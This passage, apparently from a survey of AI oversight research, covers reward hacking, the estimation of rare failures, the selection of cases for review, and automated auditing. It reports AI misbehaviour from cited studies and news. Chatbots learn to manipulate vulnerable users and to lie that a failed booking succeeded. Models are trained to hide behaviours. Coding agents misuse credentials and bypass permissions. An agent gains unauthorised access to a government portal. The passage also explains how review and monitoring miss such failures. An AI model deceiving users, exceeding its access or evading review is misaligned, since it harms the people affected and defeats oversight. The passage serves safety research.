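The proof supports a narrower conclusion. The extreme rarity comes from the construction, not from the number of states. If the 20 states were equally likely, seeing them all would take about 72 random draws on average. The proposition also includes no optimiser, so it shows that samples can miss a rare state but not that an AI will reach it. Because each objective in the model lies between 0 and 1, a state that remains this rare in use hardly affects its average value. Real overseers can also simulate a rare state instead of waiting for a random sample to include it. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the safety-critical parts of the state space, which is compatible with these points.

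*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts the finding from contract economics that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. In the paper's model, an AI divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities of its output, of which the evaluation measures only K. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the AI's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of what people value. An unmeasured quality keeps only 1 − λ of its true weight, while a measured one gets additional weight from the evaluation, so the AI puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

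For example, suppose the nursing home's AI divides 100 staff hours between answering calls, which the home measures, and visiting residents who never call, which the home doesn't measure. The two tasks matter equally, and the evaluation gives calls their true weight. The benefit of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the best split is 50–50. With λ at 0.5, the AI chooses 80–20 and loses about 5% of the possible benefit. With λ at 0.9, it chooses 99–1 and loses 23%.

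Wang and Huang's second result concerns AIs that use tools. Because tools can interact in pairs, the number of qualities to evaluate grows roughly with the square of the number of tools, and they argue that evaluation budgets will not keep up. If a tenth of all pairs interact and evaluators can make two checks per tool, they can measure everything at 10 tools, about a third at 100 and 4% at 1,000. Wang and Huang infer from this declining coverage that reward hacking becomes more severe without bound.

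The measured share does fall under these assumptions, but the inference about severity also requires the distortion to grow as that share shrinks, which Wang and Huang's first result does not establish. In the square-root example, extended to many qualities with λ at 0.5, reducing the measured share from half to 1% lowers the loss from 5% to 0.5% if each measured quality keeps its weight, because an AI that hardly anyone evaluates mostly follows the values it already has. If the evaluation's total weight instead stays constant and is concentrated on the few qualities still measured, the same reduction raises the loss from 11% to 80%. Experiments would be needed to show which case is closer to real training, and Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work. They acknowledge that effort on measured qualities can also improve unmeasured ones, and that the number of qualities depends on how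 the analyst divides them.

Counting the qualities an evaluation measures may also be misleading. Wang and Huang treat a single overall score as measuring one quality, but a single score that weighed every quality correctly would cause no distortion. Still, it is hard to know whether such a score remains correct in cases nobody has judged.

### Which errors come up for review

None of these results accounts for people correcting the trained system after seeing what it does. Developers often collect new judgements on a system's latest outputs, and users complain, both of which can expose errors that the original tests missed.

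When an optimiser exploits an error, it also makes the error easier to find. The faulty plan type made up one in 10,000 plans in the test, but once the AI always chooses it, the first plan anyone reads will be faulty. If people review a random 1% of decisions, they will come across it after 100 decisions on average. Similarly, a reader of 20 random clinical notes from the original writer would have a 28% chance of seeing one with three or more invented vital signs. This chance would rise to 99% after the training that spread the error.

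That helps only if the reader can recognise the error and its effects can be reversed. An invented blood pressure looks just like a real one, so the reader needs the transcript to recognise it. With a 1% review rate, an average of 99 faulty plans take effect before anyone reads one, and the nursing home can make up for that many bad menus but not that many overdoses.

Other errors stay rare in use. How often an error occurs depends on how often its situation arises and how often the AI then picks the overrated option. Optimisation pushes the AI towards always picking that option, but usually has little effect on how often the situation arises. An overrated plan that is available every morning soon becomes routine, but the heat-wave plan to disconnect the call buttons would still occur only once in a million decisions, however highly the AI rates it. Reviewers who read 1% of decisions would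 see it on average once in every 100 million decisions the AI makes.

An AI might also make the situation more common. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users. Some of these users were considering something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation made them more likely to give good ratings later if they did it. The chatbots learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of these users went ahead.

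Whether a case was off-distribution therefore helps explain why the value model gets it wrong. An overseer's chance of finding the error depends on how often the case occurs in use and whether she can read it.

| | Legible | Illegible |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in use** | The AI puts every resident to bed at 6 p.m., because sleeping residents press no buttons. Staff object within days. | Every month, the AI adjusts rotas and contracts in ways that gradually leave the call system without maintenance. The manager reads and approves each change. |
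| **Rare in use** | The AI disconnects the call buttons during a heat wave, a power cut and a staff shortage. Any nurse would refuse, but the case has never come up. | In the same emergency, the AI reassigns suppliers and staff, and residents suffer the effects months later. The case has never come up, and the manager could not have traced the effects if it had. |

Ordinary review works for the top left cell if the harm is reversible. Coverage fails in the bottom left cell, recognition fails in the top right, and both fail in the bottom right.

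Whether an error gets judged depends on who reviews the AI's conversations and how many they read. Williams and colleagues also trained a chatbot on simulated users who wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of the users would reward such encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from background details and encouraged them, while it gave most of the others appropriate advice. The users who received the harmful advice rated it highly, and when the researchers ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their manipulative chatbots, the results often worsened little or not at all. But a developer who read 100 random conversations would have about an 87% chance of including at least one of these users, and the harmful advice would be easy to recognise.

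Another of their chatbots tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users reacted badly when told of an error and could not see the tool's output, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. The lie was common, and a developer with the tool's log could have spotted it immediately, but users could not recognise it from the conversation.

Both experiments used language models in place of people, and the researchers wrote gullibility or dependence into the backgrounds of the vulnerable users. Real users may give subtler cues. The experiments show that training can produce such selective behaviour, but they don't measure how often it does.

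Overseers correct the common, easily recognised errors first, so a growing proportion of the remaining errors are rare, hard to recognise, or both. A long list of corrections is therefore little evidence that no such errors remain. Training against a detector can also make an error rarer or harder to recognise without removing it. When Williams and colleagues used language models to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, harmful behaviour declined in some settings, but in others the chatbots learned subtler forms of manipulation.

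## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Suppose the designers of the nursing home's AI run it on 10,000 simulated decisions and find nothing harmful. If the AI fails with probability p on each decision and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance drops to 5% when p reaches about 3 in 10,000. In general, n clean tests give an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Ten thousand clean tests are compatible with some 300 failures in a million uses. The designers would need about three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million.

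The limit holds only if each test is a separate draw from the mix of cases that the AI will meet in use. Suppose the designers wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and the AI fails either on every version of a scenario or on none. The 10,000 tests then count as only 100, and the limit is 3%. The designers also need a reliable failure detector, meaning any test, human or automatic, for whether an output or plan is harmful. If the detector catches only a fraction r of failures, the limit rises to 3/(n × r). If it misses nine failures in ten, 10,000 tests with no detected failures are compatible with 3,000 failures in a million uses.

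Designers need far fewer tests if they know what might trigger a failure. If they suspect that a heat wave, a power cut and a staff shortage together could cause trouble, they can simulate 1,000 decisions under those conditions. If they find no failures, they can estimate that the failure rate in such emergencies is at most about 0.3%. If the combination arises in one decision in a million, it would then cause at most about three failures per billion decisions. Random testing would need a billion tests without a failure to establish the same limit. But the designers have to think of the combination first, and the simulation has to resemble the real emergency.

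Even very low failure rates matter for widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day. Several groups have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to measure.

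### Failures that a single answer hides

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply when asked again. A test that collects one answer per request can therefore miss risks that more answers would reveal. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five chat models with public parameters on 313 harmful requests. Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most probable next word. It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, and an automatic judge graded them all. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

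Some of these may be the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even for a model that never failed. For Olmo, it flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests. Unless the judge errs more often on other models' answers, its mistakes can explain flags on at most about 17.9% of the requests for those models.

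### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses repeated answers to the same query to forecast failures that a test was too small to show. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, and the highest probability is likely to rise as people send more queries. Among 100 queries, it should be near the threshold for the top 1% of queries. Among 100,000, it should be near the threshold for the top 0.001%, which a test with 1,000 queries cannot measure directly.

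To extrapolate to that point, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p but spreads out the very small probabilities. Under fairly general conditions, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that the upper tail of such a quantity approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. In that case, if S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, its logarithm follows a straight line at high scores:

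log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n exceeds, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment. They then convert that score back into a probability, which is their forecast for the worst query.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1% begins at an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the top 0.1% at 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in the scores means that it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten. Using only these two points instead of the ten highest scores, the forecast is:

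| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer who drew one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably have seen no failure, yet the forecast for a million queries includes one on which the model fails about once in 15 attempts. Extending the line also magnifies small errors. If the failure rate at the top 0.1% had been 1 in 32,000, about a third as high, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 1 in 340 instead of 1 in 60.

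The same scores can also give the aggregate risk, which is the probability of at least one failure when every query gets one answer. This risk can be high even if no single query is likely to fail. A million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing produce at least one failure 63% of the time.

### How accurate the forecasts are

For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 hazardous chemical or biological substances, meant to draw out information on making them. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They did this for two of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024 and for the base model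 behind each. For comparison, they also made forecasts with a log-normal model fitted to all the scores in the test set instead of only the ten highest.

| | Straight line through the top ten | Log-normal model |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that percentage and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of more than 3,000. The method gives no margin of error, so a developer with a single forecast could not tell whether it was one of the accurate ones. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to make. The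 method underestimates less often than it overestimates, which is safer, but a third of its forecasts would still have given false reassurance.

The method did better when Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities by sampling real answers. They drew 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, although these probabilities were also much higher. They also tested less adversarial queries, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet received instructions to act as, say, a medical or business assistant and then answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal model. The margin was narrower, at 0.14 compared with 0.18, on the questions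 for which a developer would need a forecast, which are those where no instructions in the test had produced a bad choice more than half the time.

These experiments used commercial models, so they come fairly close to deployment. But a model wrote the queries, and the simulated deployments, at most a thousand times larger than the tests, were far smaller than a popular chatbot's daily traffic. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if people adapted their attacks to the model. They warn that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test, and that the test may be too small to reach the true tail.

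That last warning matters most for errors like the one in the nursing home. A forecast of this kind works if the worst cases in deployment are more extreme versions of the worst cases in the test, but the heat-wave failure is not a more extreme version of anything that happens on an ordinary day. Even if the ten scores from a thousand ordinary decisions fell on a perfect line, the forecast would not predict the heat-wave failure.

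### Making rare answers common enough to count

Drawing thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues reduce the amount needed with importance sampling, an old statistical method that samples from a source where the rare event is common and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, while an altered version gives it once in ten. A thousand attempts with the original would almost certainly produce none. The altered version would produce about 100, and each counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure because the original is 10,000 times less likely to give that answer. The total is 0.01 failures in 1,000 attempts, or one in 100,000, which matches the original model's rate.

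Angell and colleagues create the altered version by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. They average the activations separately over harmful and harmless examples, then add a multiple of the difference as the model writes. The estimate becomes erratic if the altered model differs too much from the original, so they can also mix the two or switch back to the original after the first few words. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

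The method also showed that a request's wording can greatly change the estimated risk. A language model rewrote each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording. A developer could therefore see a million harmless answers to the original and still know very little about how often the model would answer harmfully when users phrase the request differently. Developers have to estimate risk over many wordings. Angell and colleagues show that this can work, because estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst-case risk among the other 70% well.

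A developer could apply this method to a deployed chatbot, but outside auditors usually lack the necessary access to the model's internals. The published tests used fairly small models that answered a single message without intermediate reasoning, so they do not cover an AI that carries out a plan over many steps. The altered model may also seldom produce some kinds of harmful answer that the original gives. Most estimates would then be too low, with an occasional one far too high.

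Liu and colleagues use weighted ensemble sampling, which works with the original model instead of an altered one. The model writes many answers at once, and the method pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups. Answers in the same group should have similar chances of turning out harmful. The method then duplicates answers in groups that have few and removes some from crowded groups. Every answer carries a weight, and each group's total weight stays the same, so a poor grouping makes the final estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The method groups answers by the model's activations early on, when there is little text to judge, and later by an automatic harm score.

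In a test with a very small story-writing model, the true probability of a toxic story was about 1.24 in 100,000. One of the better versions of the method gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 runs. Single runs were much less reliable, with a standard deviation larger than the estimate, and Liu and colleagues calculated that this version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With Llama-3.1-8B and three categories of harmful request, the average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. The probabilities in this experiment were between 0.25% and 4%, so the results do not show how the method performs on large models when failures are one in a million.

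### When the situation is rare

Sampling more answers to the same question doesn't help with the heat wave, because the situation itself is rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies this kind of rarity under the name low-probability estimation, which means estimating how often a model's output has a precisely defined property when its inputs come from a known distribution and the property is too rare for random sampling to find. If the true probability is far below 1/n, n random inputs will almost always produce no example, and the estimate will be zero whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20.

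Wu and Hilton used tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two or four layers. A program generated each input by drawing tokens (words or fragments of words) independently of one another, and the rare event was the model predicting one particular token next. They chose target tokens whose probabilities of being predicted were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, as measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model.

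One approach, importance sampling over inputs, favours inputs that make the target token more likely, finds some that produce it, and corrects the estimate for this biased sampling. The other, activation extrapolation, does not need to find any input that produces the token. It records the model's activations on random inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would output the target token. The better version of this method splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, as if the two were independent. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

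Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because finding an input that causes the rare output can be impossible. They describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but anyone can easily estimate the probability of that code by treating the output as random. An AI that misbehaves only when it receives a secret password could pose a similar problem, because a search would fail to find the password.

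Wu and Hilton's experiments resemble real deployment much less than the experiments on chat models do. Real prompts are not strings of independent words, and a developer worried about one particular word could block it. They say the behaviours people worry about probably involve long outputs or actions in the outside world.

### Splitting one rare event into many common ones

For the rarest failures, input searches often find no example and give an estimate of zero. Treating parts of the activations as independent avoids zeros but tends to overestimate the probability. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tries a third approach, multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion is about as rare as 30 heads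 in a row, and estimating 30 probabilities of one half is much easier than waiting for the whole sequence.

Their method applies this idea to activations. It first fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary inputs produce and draws a population from it. Each member gets a score for how close the model is to choosing the target token. The method then sets a threshold that a known fraction of the population exceeds, discards the members below it and copies the survivors. It makes small random changes to the copies so that they differ, but rejects any change that takes a copy below the threshold. The method then raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the model chooses the target token. The estimate is the product of all the surviving fractions.

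Parulekar and Liu also address how to grade estimates that come out as zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error becomes infinite at zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In real use, nobody has those. Parulekar and Liu instead measure the error of an estimate p, when the truth is q, with the integral

∫ (t − q) / (t + ε)^α dt, taken from q to p

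Weighting the result then makes the penalty for a tenfold error about the same at every level of rarity. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. If ε is negligible, a tenfold error carries the same penalty in both directions at α = 1.5, while at α = 2 the penalty for a tenfold underestimate is nearly five times that for a tenfold overestimate.

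The best-performing method depended on α. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark with α = 1.5, multilevel splitting performed best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. With α = 2, the older activation method did better because it tends to overestimate, and the heavier penalty applies to underestimates. For a nursing home that wants to know if its AI might cut off the call buttons, the method that tends to overestimate is probably the better choice, though it will cause some false alarms.

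The true values in the benchmark are uncertain. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of nearly 50%. Any mistake in the fitted distribution also carries over into the method's estimates, and the method may count extreme activations that no text could produce. Parulekar and Liu call their estimates diagnostic evidence rather than safety certification, and they have not tested the method on any model with more than four layers.

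### Estimating without running the network

Researchers can also calculate an estimate from a network's weights alone, without running any inputs through the network. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) show this for simple networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, a later paper from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work. They study multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a simple function to the results. They start with a mathematical description of the inputs, which follow a bell curve, and calculate how each layer changes that description. It consists of averages, measures of how the activations vary together and, for greater accuracy, terms for departures from a bell curve. At the last layer, the description gives the average output.

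Wu and colleagues prove that, for a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version of this method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling. The proof covers a restricted class of functions between the layers. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the best versions needed about a thousandth as much computation as sampling for networks with two hidden layers, and between a hundredth and a tenth as much for networks with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

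The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step of the network so that its average output equalled the probability of crossing a high threshold. The method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. At that probability, 5,695 random samples would contain no such event about 99% of the time.

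If this worked for real AI systems, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in any test. It does not yet work for trained networks. The guarantees cover only networks with random weights, and the calculation ignores the structure that training gives the weights. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They expect that an extension to trained networks would have to use the training history. It would also have to handle real text, for which nobody has a formula like the one for a bell curve. This method is further from use on a deployed model than the others.

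### The inputs and the failure detector

Every method described here needs a distribution of inputs and a failure detector, and flaws in either can make the estimate wrong. If the nursing home's simulator never combines a heat wave with a power cut, the estimated rate of failures in that emergency is zero, however precise the method. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution wide enough to give every possible input some probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. This would remove the need to guess the trigger, but a single trigger would have an extremely small probability in such a distribution, perhaps far below the one in a billion that current methods can handle in tiny models. They add that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not meet it by accident.

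Better sampling cannot make up for a detector that does not recognise the harm. Suppose the designers simulate the manager's year of gradual changes a million times and count a failure only when she objects. She approves the plan every time, so the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million. Yet in every simulation the plan leaves residents without a working call system. A detector that checked at the end of the year whether someone answers a resident's call would give a failure rate near 100%, but the designers would have to think of that check.

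Using an AI as the detector doesn't remove this difficulty. Wu and Hilton mention that one could define "writes buggy code" as GPT-4 answering yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The estimate would then measure how often GPT-4 reports bugs, which excludes any it misses. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently strong misaligned system could produce harmful behaviour that evades detection.

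A developer can sometimes measure a newly recognised harm by regrading old samples instead of starting again. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for a toxic story until about six times as many stories counted, then regraded their existing samples. The versions that had used activations to group unfinished answers were off by 1% to 2% on average. The method of Angell and colleagues, which had concentrated on the original definition, was off by 58%. Keeping old samples does not help anyone recognise a new harm in the first place.

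## Choosing which cases a person should review

Overseers have time to judge only a small fraction of an AI's decisions, so they have to choose which ones to review. Suppose the nursing home's AI makes 10,000 plans a day, 5 of them are harmful, and the manager can review 100.

| Which 100 plans she reviews | Harmful plans she sees per day |
|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.05 |
| The top 1% on a score that puts 4 of the 5 harmful plans there | 4 |
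| The top 1% on a score that is blind to this kind of harm | 0 |

With random review, she sees one harmful plan every 20 days on average. The good score raises the share of these plans she sees from 1% to 80% without any extra work for her. The blind score does worse than random review because it rates these plans as ordinary, so they never enter the top 100. She may not notice the difference, since the blind score also gives her a full day of plans to review and may turn up plenty of other harm.

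### What each selection rule assumes

A common rule is to review the cases the AI is least certain about. To find them, designers often train several value models and look for plans on which the models disagree. The two earlier models differ only when a resident has no working button, so this rule would have a nurse judge a day without working buttons. The rule works only if the models disagree on the case that matters.

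Reviewing the most novel plans does not require any model to be right, but it relies on harmful plans looking different from earlier ones. It could catch the decision to disconnect the call buttons in a heat wave, but would probably miss the year of gradual changes to rotas and contracts, because the home has made hundreds of similar changes before.

The manager could also choose plans by their stakes, meaning how much harm a plan could do and whether anyone could undo it. Suppose 200 of the daily plans affect the call system, the medicines or the doors, and 3 of the 5 harmful plans are among them. If she reads a random half of these 200, she sees an average of 1.5 harmful plans a day, 30 times as many as with purely random review. But someone has to list the critical systems without relying on the faulty value model. A model that treats fewer button presses as better would rate removing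 the buttons as a large improvement that nobody would want to undo.

These three rules select from plans the AI has already made. In an active search for failures, people or programs construct new situations in which the AI might go wrong. Of the four approaches, only this one can test the AI on the heat wave before it happens, but it requires a realistic simulator and a way to tell which situations are worth showing to a person.

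### Asking people about behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ReQueST, a method in which people judge behaviour that a program has made up. The program learns a simulator of the environment from recorded behaviour. It uses the simulator to compose hypothetical episodes, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and together they form the value model. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. An AI uses the value model to act in the real environment only after that.

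To compose an episode τ, the program maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the simulator's estimate of how likely the episode is and J(τ) measures how useful a label for it would be. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J:

| Episodes that J favours | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Those on which the networks disagree | To get labels that are likely to change the value model |
| Those with the highest predicted reward | To expose bad behaviour that the model overrates |
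| Those with the lowest predicted reward | To add unsafe examples, which are scarce in ordinary data |
| Those least like anything already labelled | To cover more kinds of behaviour while the uncertainty estimates are still poor |

The constant λ sets how realistic the episodes have to be. If it is too low, the program may compose scenes that a person cannot interpret, and if it is too high, the program may never reach the unusual case that would reveal an error. Realistic episodes worked best in a car-racing game, while an intermediate value worked best for recognising handwritten digits.

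The clearest result comes from a simple navigation task. During training, the AI started in one corner of a square, with a trap near the opposite corner. In the test, it started close to the trap. Two comparison methods used feedback only on behaviour that the AI had carried out in the training environment. They never learned that the trap was unsafe, and the resulting AIs failed 75% of the time. ReQueST generated episodes that included the trap, learned to classify every unsafe position correctly and produced an AI that never entered one.

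Reddy and colleagues built this task so that a method confined to the starting area would fail, and they describe part of it as a sanity check. In the digit task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test only 0 to 4, but the simulator could produce the missing digits because it had been trained on all ten. A simulator trained only on ordinary days at the nursing home would not have this advantage with the heat wave. The experiments also used simulated users who labelled every step by the true reward, so they did not test whether people would recognise the harm.

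In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people. The AI had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator, and 10 hours rating simulated video clips. The first 500 clips came from random actions. For the next 200, the program searched for behaviour that the value model rated very high or very low, and did not use disagreement or novelty to choose clips. The method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors caused most of the remaining falls by mistake while exploring. On average, the AI collected two of the three apples.

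Rahtz and colleagues say they assume only that a person can recognise when an episode contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. Their experiment made this easy, because the instructions told contractors to give negative ratings near the edge. The experiment shows that people can teach a value model about a danger they already know with moderate effort, but it does not show how often they would notice a danger that nobody had mentioned.

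### Proposing situations where the current reward fails

A designer can also correct the value model directly by rewriting its reward function. He and Dragan (2021) observe in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* that designers normally write a reward that works in the situations they have in mind, then revise it each time they meet one where it fails. The paper's method searches for such situations during development instead of leaving their discovery to chance.

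The method treats the designer's reward as evidence about what she wants, in the same way as inverse reward design. If the true reward is w, the probability that she writes down the reward v after looking at a set of environments is proportional to

exp(β × the total true reward, under w, of the behaviour that v produces in those environments)

A larger β means a more careful designer. A reward w remains plausible if the resulting behaviour is good under w in all the environments she has seen, even if w would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. The program keeps a collection of plausible rewards, considers many new environments, and shows the designer the environment it predicts will narrow the collection most. She revises the reward so that it works there too, and the process repeats.

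He and Dragan tested this on a simplified self-driving car that has to merge into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, the method led to better rewards than showing random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful environments it proposed looked easy. In one, the road was nearly empty, with two other cars on it, but the current reward made the self-driving car crash.

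They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who revised rewards over four rounds with each method. The experts' final rewards caused the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the program had chosen the environments by expected information. In some of the proposals that the experts rated as the worst failures, the car narrowly avoided a collision. These proposals broke none of the seven rules used to count violations, so a search for broken rules would have missed them.

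The method assumes that some setting of the reward function produces the right behaviour everywhere, and that the development environments include whatever the car will encounter in use. Designers can add a missing feature, after which the program recomputes its estimate of the reward function from all their earlier answers. But the program chooses environments using the features it already has, so nothing directs it toward an environment that would reveal a missing feature.

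### Automated auditors

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models to search for bad behaviour in other language models. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, summarises several such systems. Marks and colleagues built agents that look for deception and hidden goals, and used them to test Claude Opus 4 before its release. In Petri, by Fronsdal and colleagues, a researcher specifies a suspicion, and an auditor model then invents a scenario, simulates any tool results and talks to the model under test over many turns. Bloom, by Gupta and colleagues, examines a particular behaviour in more depth.

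To test such auditors, researchers need models whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models that its developers trained to have hidden behaviours and to resist disclosing them. An investigator agent questions a model, using various tools, and then predicts the hidden behaviour. The tools' effectiveness varied greatly with how the developers had trained the model. Some tools also turned up the right explanation but the agent didn't make good use of it, so an agent can have the key evidence and still fail to report it.

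Capable models increasingly recognise artificial tests and behave differently in them. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, therefore start with part of a real session between a user and a coding agent, which an auditor continues and steers towards a chosen kind of overreach. Across 900 audits, the agents mentioned that they might be in a test no more often than in the original sessions, although an agent could suspect a test without mentioning it. The audits covered three models and three kinds of overreach, and a different model did worst on each. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to misuse a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to bypass file permissions, and Kimi K3 to treat diagnostic questions as instructions. If a developer had tested for only one kind of overreach, the models' ranking would have depended on which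 kind it was.

An auditor can run many more tests than a person can, but Petri and the continuation audits both start from a behaviour that someone has named. An auditor told to look for neglected residents might find the heat-wave plan, while one looking for deception could easily miss it, because the plan involves no lie. These searches also show only that a failure can happen, and don't measure how often it will happen in use.

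Developers can run a similar search through records of their systems' past actions, but it may find harm only long after the event. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government statistics portal in June 2026, which OpenAI said it learned of only in August. OpenAI has since said that it spends more than US$500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its AI models help with the review because people could read only a tiny fraction of the data. What staff learn about the incidents therefore depends heavily on what those models select.

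### When every model makes the same mistake

The main weakness of selecting cases by uncertainty is that all the models can make the same error with high confidence. Suppose the nursing home trains three value models on its records of button presses. The models differ on how much a press at night matters compared with one at noon, but all three treat a resident who does not press the button as content. The manager's 100 reviews then go to plans that affect night-time calls. She never reviews the plan to remove the buttons, because all three models give it a very high score with little uncertainty.

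Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe this mathematically. In a simple version, each model's score is the true value plus an error that all the models share and an error of its own. Write S for the variance of the shared error, D for the variance of each model's own error and J for the number of models. If all these errors are independent of one another, then

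variance of the error in the average score = S + D/J

expected disagreement = D × (J − 1)/J

The shared error does not appear in the second formula at all. With four models, disagreement can even point the wrong way:

| | Shared variance S | Own variance D | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that make the same mistakes | 9 | 1 | 9.25 | 0.75 |
| Models that make different mistakes | 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 6.75 |

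The models in the first row agree far more, but their average is much less reliable.

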